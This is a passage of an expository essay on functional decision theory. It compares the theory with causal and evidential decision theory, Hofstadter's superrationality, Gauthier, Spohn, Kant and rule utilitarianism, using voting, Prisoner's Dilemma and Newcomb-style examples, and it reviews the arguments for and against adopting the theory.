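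Yudkowsky would have her weigh the whole group's costs against the consequences of the whole group voting. But FDT uses the agent's own utilities, and a self-interested Fiona counts only her own $40. Suppose instead that she cares about everyone equally, and that Kang's victory would bring $10 to each of 100,000 residents, or $1,000,000 in all. One vote then has an expected benefit of $100 and costs $40, so Carl would vote too if he shared her values. A bloc's benefits and costs are both *m* times as large, so its size doesn't affect whether voting is worthwhile. The bloc matters to an altruist's decision only when she is fairly sure a single vote won't decide the election, for instance because she knows Kang is 613 votes behind.

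FDT also doesn't always recommend that everyone in the bloc vote. Suppose that 10,000 people share the self-interested Fiona's decision function, and all know that Kang will lose by 613 votes without theirs. If everyone votes, each gains $960. But if they can randomize, the function could return "vote with probability 7%". About 700 would then vote, Kang would win more than 99.9% of the time, and each member would pay $2.80 on average.

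### Who belongs to the bloc

In these calculations, *m* is the number of people whose turnout would change if the function's output changed. Someone who votes out of habit or duty would vote either way, so her vote affects the margin but doesn't add to *m*. She might belong to the bloc if her habit began with the same kind of decision as Fiona's, but people who vote because their parents did would not. People who never vote are also outside the bloc.

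The remaining people won't all run the same algorithm, and Yudkowsky leaves open what they need to share. Perhaps it is one step in their reasoning, such as "my vote can't matter, so I'll stay at home". Rejecting that step would lead only those whose decision depends on it to vote. Someone who lives across the street from the polling place might vote regardless, and someone who would lose a day's pay might still stay at home. Alternatively, people might share a threshold for how much trouble is worth taking, which varies somewhat from person to person, though Yudkowsky finds it harder to see how to extract this from so many different decisions.

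Few voters have heard of FDT. Yudkowsky suggests that if the bloc includes only people who reason explicitly by such a theory, perhaps they should not bother to vote until more people know about it. Alternatively, he suggests, the theory merely removes an obstacle created by causal theory, and its followers could then vote on the same grounds as everyone else, as part of a much larger bloc. That is doubtful for someone who calculates whether to vote, because ordinary voters don't do the calculation, and their turnout would be the same even if hers favored staying at home.

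Even weak dependence could justify voting if it extended to many people. Suppose each of 20,000 Kang supporters has a 5% chance of following Fiona's output, so the expected number of followers is 1,000. If every margin is equally likely, only that expected number matters to her, and 1,000 is enough that she should vote. If the true chance is 1%, the expected number is 200, which is too few, and she should stay at home. Nobody has a method for determining which of these chances is correct.

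### Supporters of the other side

Kodos's supporters also have to decide whether to vote, and if they reason as Fiona does, her decision may bring them out as well. Suppose the output "vote" brings out 1,000 supporters of Kang and 900 of Kodos. Kang then gains a net 100 votes, which is worth only $10 to Fiona, so she stays at home. If the numbers are reversed, the output "vote" makes Kang less likely to win, and she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble.

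Whether the two sides cancel depends on what their reasoning has in common. If everybody asks only "is voting worth two hours of my time?", it is plausible that both sides reason in parallel. But if Kang's supporters vote because he promised to keep the local hospital open, Kodos's supporters have no matching reason. And people with different goals may have separate outputs even if they reason in the same way, like the players who wanted money for a hospital and an opera house.

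Yudkowsky suggests that a voter's two decisions may correlate with those of different blocs. Her decision whether to vote might correlate with that of a large group, and her choice of candidate with that of a smaller group who judge candidates as she does. The smaller group can still be powerful, because each person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes. If 307 of Kodos's voters had switched, Kang would have won the last election by 50,527 votes to 50,526.

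An evidential voter also considers what her choice indicates about other people. Yudkowsky expects her to see much less effect than a functional voter does, because by election day she has seen how many people like her voted in earlier elections, or a friend has told her that he voted. Her own vote then gives her little new evidence about others. Eve takes both boxes for the same reason when she can see into them. But an evidential voter also counts correlations that a functional voter ignores. If supporters of Kang are unusually busy this week for some reason she doesn't know about, her own reluctance to vote may be evidence that they will stay home, even though their decisions don't depend on hers. Her estimate could therefore be higher or lower than Fiona's.

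### The voter's illusion

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. In the second test, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of long life.

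In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates considered an imaginary election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes on the paper, describes the set-up. The students imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. One group read that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. The students then said whether they would vote and whether their decision would affect other supporters of Party A.

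One vote had the same causal impact under either theory, but only the second let a student imagine that her voting could induce like-minded people to vote. More students said they would vote under that theory. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think their decision would affect the others.

This is evidence that some people treat their own choice as a sign of what others will do, and that this belief makes them more willing to vote. But the students only answered a questionnaire, and Wikisum's notes express doubt that people would behave the same way in a real election. The experiment also can't distinguish evidential reasoning from functional reasoning. Eve would find her vote better news under the second theory. Fiona, too, might vote only under that theory, if enough supporters of Party A shared her function, because the two parties' turnouts cancel out under the first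 theory.

Quattrone and Tversky present both experiments as tests of one tendency, but a functional theorist would treat the two differently. Holding an arm in cold water can't change how long someone will live, and life expectancy doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function. The cold water test therefore resembles the smoking lesion, and Fiona would take her arm out when it hurt. In the voting experiment, other voters also make decisions, so their choices could depend on the same function as a student's. A student's belief about whether they do is not evidence either way. To estimate *m*, a researcher would need to know how many people would have acted differently if their shared reasoning had led to a different conclusion.

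### Saving water

Other public goods raise the same question about *m*, often without an opposing side. Suppose a town of 1,000 households is short of water. Each household that cuts back saves every household, including itself, $0.20 on trucked-in water. Cutting back is a nuisance that each household would pay $50 to avoid.

A household that follows causal decision theory and cares only about its own costs doesn't cut back, because it would lose $49.80. If *m* households' decisions depend on the same function, each gains a net $0.20 × *m* − $50 when the function outputs "cut back", so a household that follows functional decision theory cuts back if *m* is above 250. Nobody wants the town to run short, so no opposing group cancels the savings.

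But if 800 households would save water out of habit anyway, at most 200 are left to form a bloc. If the bloc cut back, each member would gain at most $40 at a cost of $50, so a self-interested household that follows functional decision theory would keep watering its lawn.

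## Superrationality, dispositions and universal moral rules

A neighbour who sees the household watering its lawn may ask what would happen if everyone did that. The question is much older than FDT, and several theories of choice and morality rest on some version of it. Many of them recommend cooperating in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, as FDT does, but for different reasons, so their recommendations differ from FDT's when the players are less alike.

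### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) reprints a June 1983 column about a game he ran with twenty friends. Each friend chose C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", and that choice counted as their move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator got nothing. The friends could not consult anyone, and each was to aim only to maximize their own earnings.

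If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43 and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15.

Hofstadter had hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. If reasoning alone settles the answer, he argued, all rational players will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The only possible results are then $57 each if everyone cooperates or $19 each if everyone defects, so a rational player who prefers $57 cooperates. He held that this argument applies even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. He called players "superrational" if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on.

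FDT makes the same central comparison as Hofstadter, between a world where the common reasoning returns C and one where it returns D. But the schoolchild can't make the answer 39 by preferring it. Similarly, if reason recommends defection, all rational players will defect, and their agreement doesn't change that. Hofstadter saw that "choose" is an awkward word for reaching a conclusion by logic. The word is less awkward in FDT, because the shared computation searches for the best output, so the players' preference for $57 determines what it returns.

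The theories also differ over mixed groups. Hofstadter's argument covers players who are all superrational, while Fiona can work out whether enough players share her function to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that *k* of the other nineteen make the move her function returns, *c* cooperate regardless, and the rest defect. Cooperating earns her 3*k* + 3*c*, and defecting earns her 19 + 4*c*, so she cooperates if 3*k* is greater than 19 + *c*. If six friends cooperate regardless, at least nine of the other thirteen would have to share her function.

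Hofstadter reports that nearly everyone missed his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Another friend did not want to be named in print as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. If none of their moves depended on her function, Fiona would have defected and earned $43 instead of the $18 from cooperating.

Scott Buresh came close to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated that number as fixed and calculated that defecting would pay more. Fiona would also use herself as a model, but her prediction would change with her answer.

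In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars if nobody else sends one. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one particular number. The probability that exactly one of them sends a telegram is (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, so each has a 1.9% chance of winning. A player who rolls any other number may wonder why she shouldn't send a telegram anyway, since she can't win otherwise. Hofstadter answers that she would then never really have decided to obey the die.

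FDT gives a reason to obey the rule. If Fiona's function returns "send" for a bad roll, all twenty send and nobody wins. If it returns "don't send", she keeps her 1.9% chance of winning, because she doesn't condition on the roll. A timeless agent does condition on the roll, and finds that she wins nothing either way.

Hofstadter's method also requires a symmetric game, in which the players can pick the best outcome where they all do the same thing. Fourny designed his procedure to extend the idea to players with different payoffs. FDT doesn't require symmetry, and it applies to Newcomb's problem even though the predictor and the agent have different roles.

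### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asks which disposition a self-interested person should choose to have. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits her most given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she takes to share her disposition, as long as cooperation leaves her better off than general defection would, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

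Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator 0, and that half the population are constrained maximizers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognize each other, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one. Their average payoffs are

Constrained: ½ × (1 + *p*) + ½ × (1 − *q*) = 1 + *p*/2 − *q*/2

Straightforward: ½ × (1 + 2*q*) + ½ × 1 = 1 + *q*

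The constrained disposition is better when *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, it earns 1.3 and the unconstrained disposition earns 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, they earn 1.25 and 1.3 respectively.

Gauthier then argues that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. Carl can accept the calculation but reject this step. He may wish he had been a constrained maximizer and still think defecting is rational now that his partner has decided to trust him. Fiona doesn't need the step, because she compares outputs when she chooses.

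The two theories disagree when trust depends on something other than how the agent decides. Suppose Fiona's partner trusts anyone who went to a certain school, and this is usually a good guide to who will cooperate. A constrained maximizer in Fiona's place would cooperate if she recognized him as a fellow cooperator. Fiona defects, because he would have trusted her whatever her decision function returned.

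In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier revised his view to hold that a person should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test when she pays, since without the plan to pay she would still be in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays after tails is $100 worse off than if she had never planned to pay, so she may refuse under Gauthier's test, whereas under FDT she pays.

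Schwarz objects to judging a disposition by its rewards. He describes a reversed game, Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon gives the million to agents with a two-boxing disposition, and he considers it completely analogous to the original. This is a problem for anyone who infers from one-boxers' winnings that one-boxing is the right disposition in general. It is less of a problem for Fiona if the demon bases its decision on what she would do in the game she is actually playing, because she then takes one box in the original and both in the reversed version.

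### Acting as if bound

A person who can't bind herself could still do what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this into a rule that he calls cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. She scores each strategy with her initial probabilities and utilities:

CoEU(CS) = Σ P₀(*w* : CS) × U₀(*w*)

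where *w* runs over the ways the world might be. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Because a decision problem includes her current beliefs, a strategy can still tell her to respond to what she has learned. Unlike Gauthier's rule, Meacham's requires no earlier plan and no willpower.

The rule helps in a puzzle that contains no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them one after another, faster and faster, until he has offered them all within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½, the second ¼, and so on. If the agent accepts infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which costs her 10. Any single piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so a causal agent accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A cohesive agent may adopt the strategy of accepting, say, the first ten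 pieces, which is worth about 0.999. (No strategy is best, since an eleventh piece would add a little more, so Meacham permits any that comes close enough.)

FDT as published doesn't clearly avoid this problem. Fiona sets her output for one piece at a time, and if she holds her outputs for the other pieces fixed, she also accepts every piece. To avoid it, she needs the version of FDT in which she chooses a whole policy.

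Meacham's rule has a causal and an evidential form, which differ in how the agent calculates P₀(*w* : CS). The causal form recommends taking both boxes if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, since none of the agent's strategies could then have affected it. FDT still recommends taking one box if the forecast depends on the agent's decision function.

The evidential form one-boxes there, as updateless EDT does. But Meacham imagines an agent whose initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes. An evidential agent who has always known that box B is empty never expects to gain by one-boxing, so takes both boxes. If the contents are downstream of her function's output in Fiona's graph, she recomputes them, as in the transparent version, and takes one box.

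In a footnote, Meacham sketches a global rule that assigns a strategy to every possible agent, meant to coordinate different people's acts. His formula appears to value outcomes by the deciding agent's own utilities. If so, in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma each twin most prefers the assignment in which she defects and the other cooperates, so both defect. FDT rules out these assignments because one function produces both twins' moves.

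### Spohn's early decision

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 until he came to doubt the usual explanation for why two-boxers win less money. They say that the predictor rewards irrationality, which began to sound "self-pitying" to him. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that a causal theorist should take one box.

He begins with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether she has the intention. By noon, the scan has already determined whether she gets the money, so she has no reason to drink. She can foresee this, so it seems she can't honestly intend to drink the toxin.

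Spohn replies that she should decide before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Her decision then has two ordinary effects:

Scanner reading ← Decision → Drinking

The best decision is to drink. He draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem, replacing the reading with the prediction and drinking with taking a box. Anyone who simplifies the graph by removing the decision must draw an arrow from the act back to the prediction. This arrow represents only their common cause, not any influence on the past.

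Fiona's graph has the same shape, but Spohn's arrows are all causal, so the decision must come before the prediction. But in the usual story, the agent first hears of the game when standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may discover then that she was committed to one box all along, much as most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher’s paradox*, also argue from a common cause, and compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone.

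A function's output isn't tied to a particular time, so Fiona doesn't need to commit in advance. If a predictor worked out her choice before she was born, Spohn's argument gives her no reason to take one box, because no decision of hers yet existed to cause the prediction. The argument also doesn't extend directly to twins in separate rooms, since neither twin's decision causes the other's.

The theories also disagree about one version of a smoking case. Spohn agrees with Fiona that a person should smoke if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, he concludes that a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke. Spohn's decision node contains the agent's beliefs and desires, whereas Fiona's contains only an output. She can't change her desires by returning "refrain", so if the harmful desire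 is already among her goals, she smokes.

### What if everyone did that?

The best-known rule of this kind in ethics is Immanuel Kant's. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that a person should act only on a maxim, a principle behind her act, that she could also will as a universal law. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so he can't will his maxim as a universal law.

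FDT gives the same answer as Kant for some lenders but not for others. Suppose Fiona needs a $1,000 loan so urgently that it is worth $1,500 to her, and repaying it would cost her $1,000. She will never see the lender again, and nobody can force her to pay. One lender questions borrowers and judges with accuracy *q* whether they will repay. Another lends to anyone with a steady job, which Fiona has.

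| | Lender who judges whether she will repay | Lender who asks only about her job |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona's function returns "repay" | $500 × *q* | $500 |
| It returns "keep the money" | $1,500 × (1 − *q*) | $1,500 |
| FDT's advice | Repay if *q* is above 75% | Keep the money |
| Kant's test | Repay | Repay |

The second lender's decision doesn't depend on what Fiona's function returns. If she doesn't repay her loan, other borrowers might not repay theirs, and such loans might disappear, but she doesn't need another. Kant's test doesn't excuse her on these grounds, because it depends on what she can will everyone to do, not on how many people would actually do it.

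Fourny mentions a related imperative from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, which forbids an act that would have been impossible if others had foreseen it. Under this rule, as under FDT, the hitchhiker should pay, since a driver who foresaw her refusal would have left her in the desert. But the rule also seems to require the victim of mechanical blackmail to pay, since a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would have sent no letter, and there would have been nothing to refuse. Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses for that same reason.

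Rule utilitarians ask which rules would be best for everyone if people generally followed them. The difficulty is what to do when others don't follow them. The philosopher Donald Regan discusses a case in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Whiff and Poof each have a button, and the numbers give the total good for everyone.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
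| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the result is 6 and neither can improve it alone, so a utilitarian who judges one act at a time finds neither choice wrong. Following the rule "push" would produce 10 if both did it, but 0 if only one did. Under Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, each agent should join whoever else is willing to cooperate in producing the best results possible, given what the non-cooperators will do. Whiff therefore pushes if Poof is a fellow cooperator, and otherwise does whatever Poof does.

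A Fiona who cared equally about everyone would usually do the same, since she also treats some people's acts as linked to hers and the rest as fixed. But Regan's cooperators must recognize one another's willingness to cooperate, and they all aim at the general good, whereas FDT works for any aim. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two guilty prisoners do best if both stay silent. Selfish prisoners who share Fiona's decision function would stay silent, but Regan's cooperators would confess if the public were better off with them in jail.

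The economist John Roemer still assumes that people are self-interested and changes only the question they ask when deciding what to do. In what he calls a simple Kantian equilibrium, each person does what she would most like everyone to do. (If people differ, each asks instead whether she would like everyone to scale their effort up or down by the same proportion.) Suppose ten people fish a lake, and each hour of fishing earns $100 minus $1 for every hour the ten fish in total. If each fishes for *e* hours, each earns *e* × (100 − 10*e*), which reaches its maximum of $250 when *e* is 5. If each instead chooses her own best hours while treating the others' as fixed, each fishes for about 9.1 hours and earns only about $83.

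Ten copies of Fiona also fish for 5 hours each. But suppose her nine companions follow Roemer's rule, and would fish for 5 hours whatever her function returned. She then earns *e* × (55 − *e*), which peaks at $756.25 when she fishes for 27.5 hours, while each companion's earnings fall from $250 to $137.50. Roemer did not design his theory to protect Kantians from someone who does this, and he expects people to keep to the rule only while they trust others to do so. FDT, however, recommends acting this way whenever the others neither share her function nor anticipate her.

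### Drescher's case for moral conduct

Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* tries to derive ethics from this kind of reasoning. Clark's review, also titled *Good and Real*, sets out the argument. Drescher holds that an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, through what he calls a subjunctive means-end relation. He argues that this relation makes it rational to act for the sake of something that is already true, such as a box being full in Newcomb's problem. On his account, self-interested people who understand the relation will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he generalizes this into a basis for the golden rule and Kant's imperative. Clark admires the attempt but says he did not find the relation intuitive, at least on a first reading.

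FDT takes nearly the same step, although it attaches the relation to a function's output rather than to the act. But the golden rule generalizes to everyone an agent's act affects, while the reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma generalizes only to people whose choices depend on hers.

This still gives a selfish agent reason for some conduct that looks moral, even towards people who can't repay her. Suppose Fiona passes an injured stranger, and helping would cost her $20. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will one day lie injured herself and be found by another passer-by who will stop only if her function returns "help". If rescue would be worth $100,000 to her, returning "help" brings her $100 on average, so she stops.

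The reasoning fails when Fiona could never change places with the one who needs help. A hen doesn't run a decision function like hers, can't predict how she will treat it, and will never find her by the roadside. The reasoning also fails for people too weak or ill to affect her, if she is sure she will never be like them. FDT can even make things worse for them, because it helps strong agents who share a decision function act together against the weak.

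A defender might ask Fiona to choose as if she doesn't yet know who she will be. She already declines to update on a coin toss, so perhaps she could decline to update on being human. But she would then have to value what happens to her in lives where she is a hen, and FDT doesn't require her to. If she does care about hens, she has a reason to spare them, but Carl would then have the same reason.

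## Arguments for adopting functional decision theory

Hofstadter, Gauthier and Spohn reach some of FDT's recommendations in other ways, so someone who likes those recommendations still needs a reason to prefer FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow FDT get more utility, act as they would have precommitted to act, are never worse off for learning something, and have no reason to switch to another theory.

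### Ending up with more

The argument from winnings runs:

1. If followers of one theory get at least as much utility as followers of its rivals in every fair problem, and more in some, that theory is the better guide to choice.
2. Followers of FDT do at least as well in every fair problem, and better in some.
3. So FDT is the better guide.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and her payoff depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses, but they have not proved that none exists.

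Causal theorists reject the first premise. Lewis, like Gibbard and Harper, answered that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, so Carl's $1,000 isn't evidence that he chose badly. A predictor can enrich the followers of any rule. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. These followers do badly in almost all situations, but they get rich if a predictor pays exactly the people who decide this way.

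Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor considers only what they will decide. They also say a causal theorist can't call FDT irrational for recommending one-boxing, since the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational. For the same reason, a functional theorist can't treat winning the million as proof that one-boxing is rational unless she can defend winnings in fair problems as the right test of rationality.

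### When a problem is fair

The informal definition rules out crude cases such as Discrimination, a problem in *Problematic Problems for TDT* in which box B is empty if the player follows TDT and otherwise holds $1 million. But the same post describes another problem that seems to meet the definition. In that problem, the predictor has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem and filled box B if that agent took one box, and she tells every player this.

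Suppose she simulated a functional agent instead. Fiona's function controls what the simulation did, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Box B is therefore full for everybody, and Carl takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The predictor pays no attention to how the player decides, or even to who she is, yet Fiona ends up with less than Carl. The result changes with the agent simulated:

| Agent the predictor simulated | Fiona's winnings | Carl's winnings |
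|---|---|---|
| A functional agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A causal agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The player herself | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor simulates the player herself, this is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

The comments on *On Functional Decision Theory* include an everyday example. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she worked out beforehand what FDT would recommend, and that she would have paid him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. Under FDT, Fred returns the $9 because he ends up with $11 instead of $10, while under causal decision theory he keeps all $20.

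Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar difficulty themselves. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes whoever acts as the copy does. For example, a player chooses between two buttons and gets $1,000 for pressing the one that the copy doesn't press. Carl can collect the money if he works out the copy's choice, but Fiona always matches the copy and gets nothing. They think Fiona's result should be compared with Carl's result in a game that punishes whoever acts like Carl, but they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem.

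To compare decision theories fairly, a theorist has to decide what to keep the same for all players. If the predictor has simulated a functional agent and everyone faces the same boxes, Carl, who follows causal decision theory, beats Fiona, who follows FDT, but Fiona wins if each player faces a simulation of herself. Schwarz objects that defining a fair problem as one whose payoff "depends only on the agent's behaviour" doesn't settle this. A causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the player can't control. An evidential theorist will count evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz grants that FDT agents do better in many fair problems on one reading of "depends", but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

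### Acts, policies and whole theories

Even if theorists agreed on a list of fair problems, they could disagree about what to score. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who threatens to ruin someone unless she pays $1. Suppose ruin would cost her $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but mistakenly threatens only one in ten million of those who would refuse.

If we score her act once the demand has arrived, paying costs $1 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If we score her policy before any demand arrives, paying costs $1 and refusing costs 10 cents on average. Schwarz would score the act, and he calls refusing insane. Fiona refuses. (She would pay if the blackmailer mistakenly threatened more than one refuser in a million.)

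Scoring a whole decision theory means adding up everything that happens to someone because she follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and strange to hide textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. He adds that a real person would do best with a collection of rough rules, because nobody could constantly calculate using any of these theories.

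It is also awkward for a functional decision theorist to judge decision theories by whether following them would be good news. If a daughter might carry a gene for cancer, MacAskill would hope that she followed evidential decision theory (EDT), because avoiding whatever the gene makes people do would be a good sign about her health. But an agent who follows functional decision theory ignores such signs when choosing.

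For a world like ours, Schwarz would instead build an agent who follows causal decision theory and cares about other people. Such an agent stays silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma if she minds her twin's prison sentence as much as her own. If she is also proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, blackmailers will tend to leave her alone. A commenter objected that this changes the agent's goals to make up for a bad strategy. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the best strategy for given goals, but Schwarz's example shows that cooperating and refusing blackmail don't require FDT.

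### Acting as one would have precommitted

The second argument starts from what even Carl would do in advance:

1. Before a predictor examines her, an agent would bind herself, if she could, to take one box or to pay the driver who rescues her.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform the act without being bound.
3. So she should take one box, and she should pay.

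Reasoning like FDT's appeals to people who have never heard of the theory. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists. Most argued instead that committing to one box would make the million likely, and many eventually agreed that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent.

A causal theorist rejects the second premise, much as Carl rejected Gauthier's step from rational dispositions to rational acts. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz denies that an agent's acts should always combine into an optimal plan. He argues that the agent controls only her present choice, so what would happen if she chose differently at other times is irrelevant.

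Yudkowsky and Soares reply that precommitment takes foresight and often money, whereas Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, gets the same benefits without either. This is true, but it repeats the argument from winnings, which they acknowledge gets its "teeth" from the other argument.

Carl could act in much the same way without accepting the second premise. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that he make one sweeping commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He has an ordinary causal reason to make it, because later predictors will take it into account. Whether a person can keep such a commitment when her life is at stake is a psychological question.

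### Free information

The third argument is aimed mainly at evidential theory:

1. A rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off.
2. An evidential agent sometimes does, and a functional agent never does.
3. So FDT has an advantage over EDT.

The first premise has a well-known proof, which I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent who learns the answer to a question can choose the best act for each answer, while one who doesn't must choose one act for all answers. In the umbrella example, suppose clear mornings stay dry. Someone who doesn't look outside does best to take the umbrella every day, which is worth 8. Someone who looks takes it on cloudy mornings, which is worth 8, and leaves it on clear ones, which is worth 10. Her average is 9, so looking is worth 1.

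Eve would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem if the predictor foresees whether she will wear one. With the blindfold, she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without it, she takes both boxes and expects $11,000. The example does not count against Carl, who takes both boxes either way.

In a post on counterexamples to Good's theorem, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". The umbrella calculation works because looking outside doesn't change the weather, but when Eve looks at the boxes, the chance that box B is full drops from 99% to 1%. So perhaps the information isn't free, and her wish for a blindfold is sensible.

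A functional theorist can reply that Eve loses out because of how she responds to what she sees. Fiona sees the same boxes and still takes only box B, so the predictor has no reason to leave it empty. But if a predictor filled the box only for people who wore a blindfold, Fiona would want one too. So the second premise holds only if we exclude predictors who reward ignorance itself.

### Recommending itself

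The fourth argument applies each theory to the question of which theory to use:

1. A correct theory of rational choice recommends its own continued use in fair problems.
2. CDT does not, but FDT does.
3. So CDT is not the correct theory, and FDT may be.

Suppose Carl can rewrite his decision procedure at noon. One predictor examined him at 11 a.m., and another will examine him at 1 p.m. Becoming a one-boxer with the second predictor raises his expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Becoming one with the first would cost him $1,000, because she has already filled her boxes. He therefore rewrites himself to take one box from the second predictor and both boxes from the first.

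Carl has stopped following CDT, but he hasn't adopted FDT, since Fiona would take one box from both. Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that in many of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, CDT and EDT would both choose FDT over themselves for later problems. For CDT, this is true only if the predictors haven't yet made their forecasts.

Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that a person may rationally plan one thing and later rationally do another. MacAskill suggests judging acts, characters and rules separately, each by its causal effects. On this view, cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the wrong act even though it is right to be a cooperator. The critique *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* similarly separates rational dispositions from beneficial ones. A commenter on its LessWrong copy replied that you are welcome to "define your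 way to victory" like this.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses. They find it odd to accept a theory by which its own followers should abandon it as soon as possible. This counts against using CDT to design an agent that can modify itself. It is weaker evidence that FDT is correct, because a simple rule against changing rules would also avoid this problem.

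The published version of FDT may also fail it. In the game where two copies with different inputs must give different answers, Fiona can expect a higher payoff if both copies first switch to choosing a whole policy, so she would want to switch.

### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case to show how demanding FDT can be. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent's choice and put a bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

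Carl and Eve pay the $100. Fiona takes Left. Let *D* be what avoiding this death is worth to her in dollars. Her two hypotheticals are:

Left: an average cost of *D* / 10²⁴

Right: a cost of about $100

Left is better unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. If *D* is $10 million, for example, Left costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle because it recommends Left even though the agent knows that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100.

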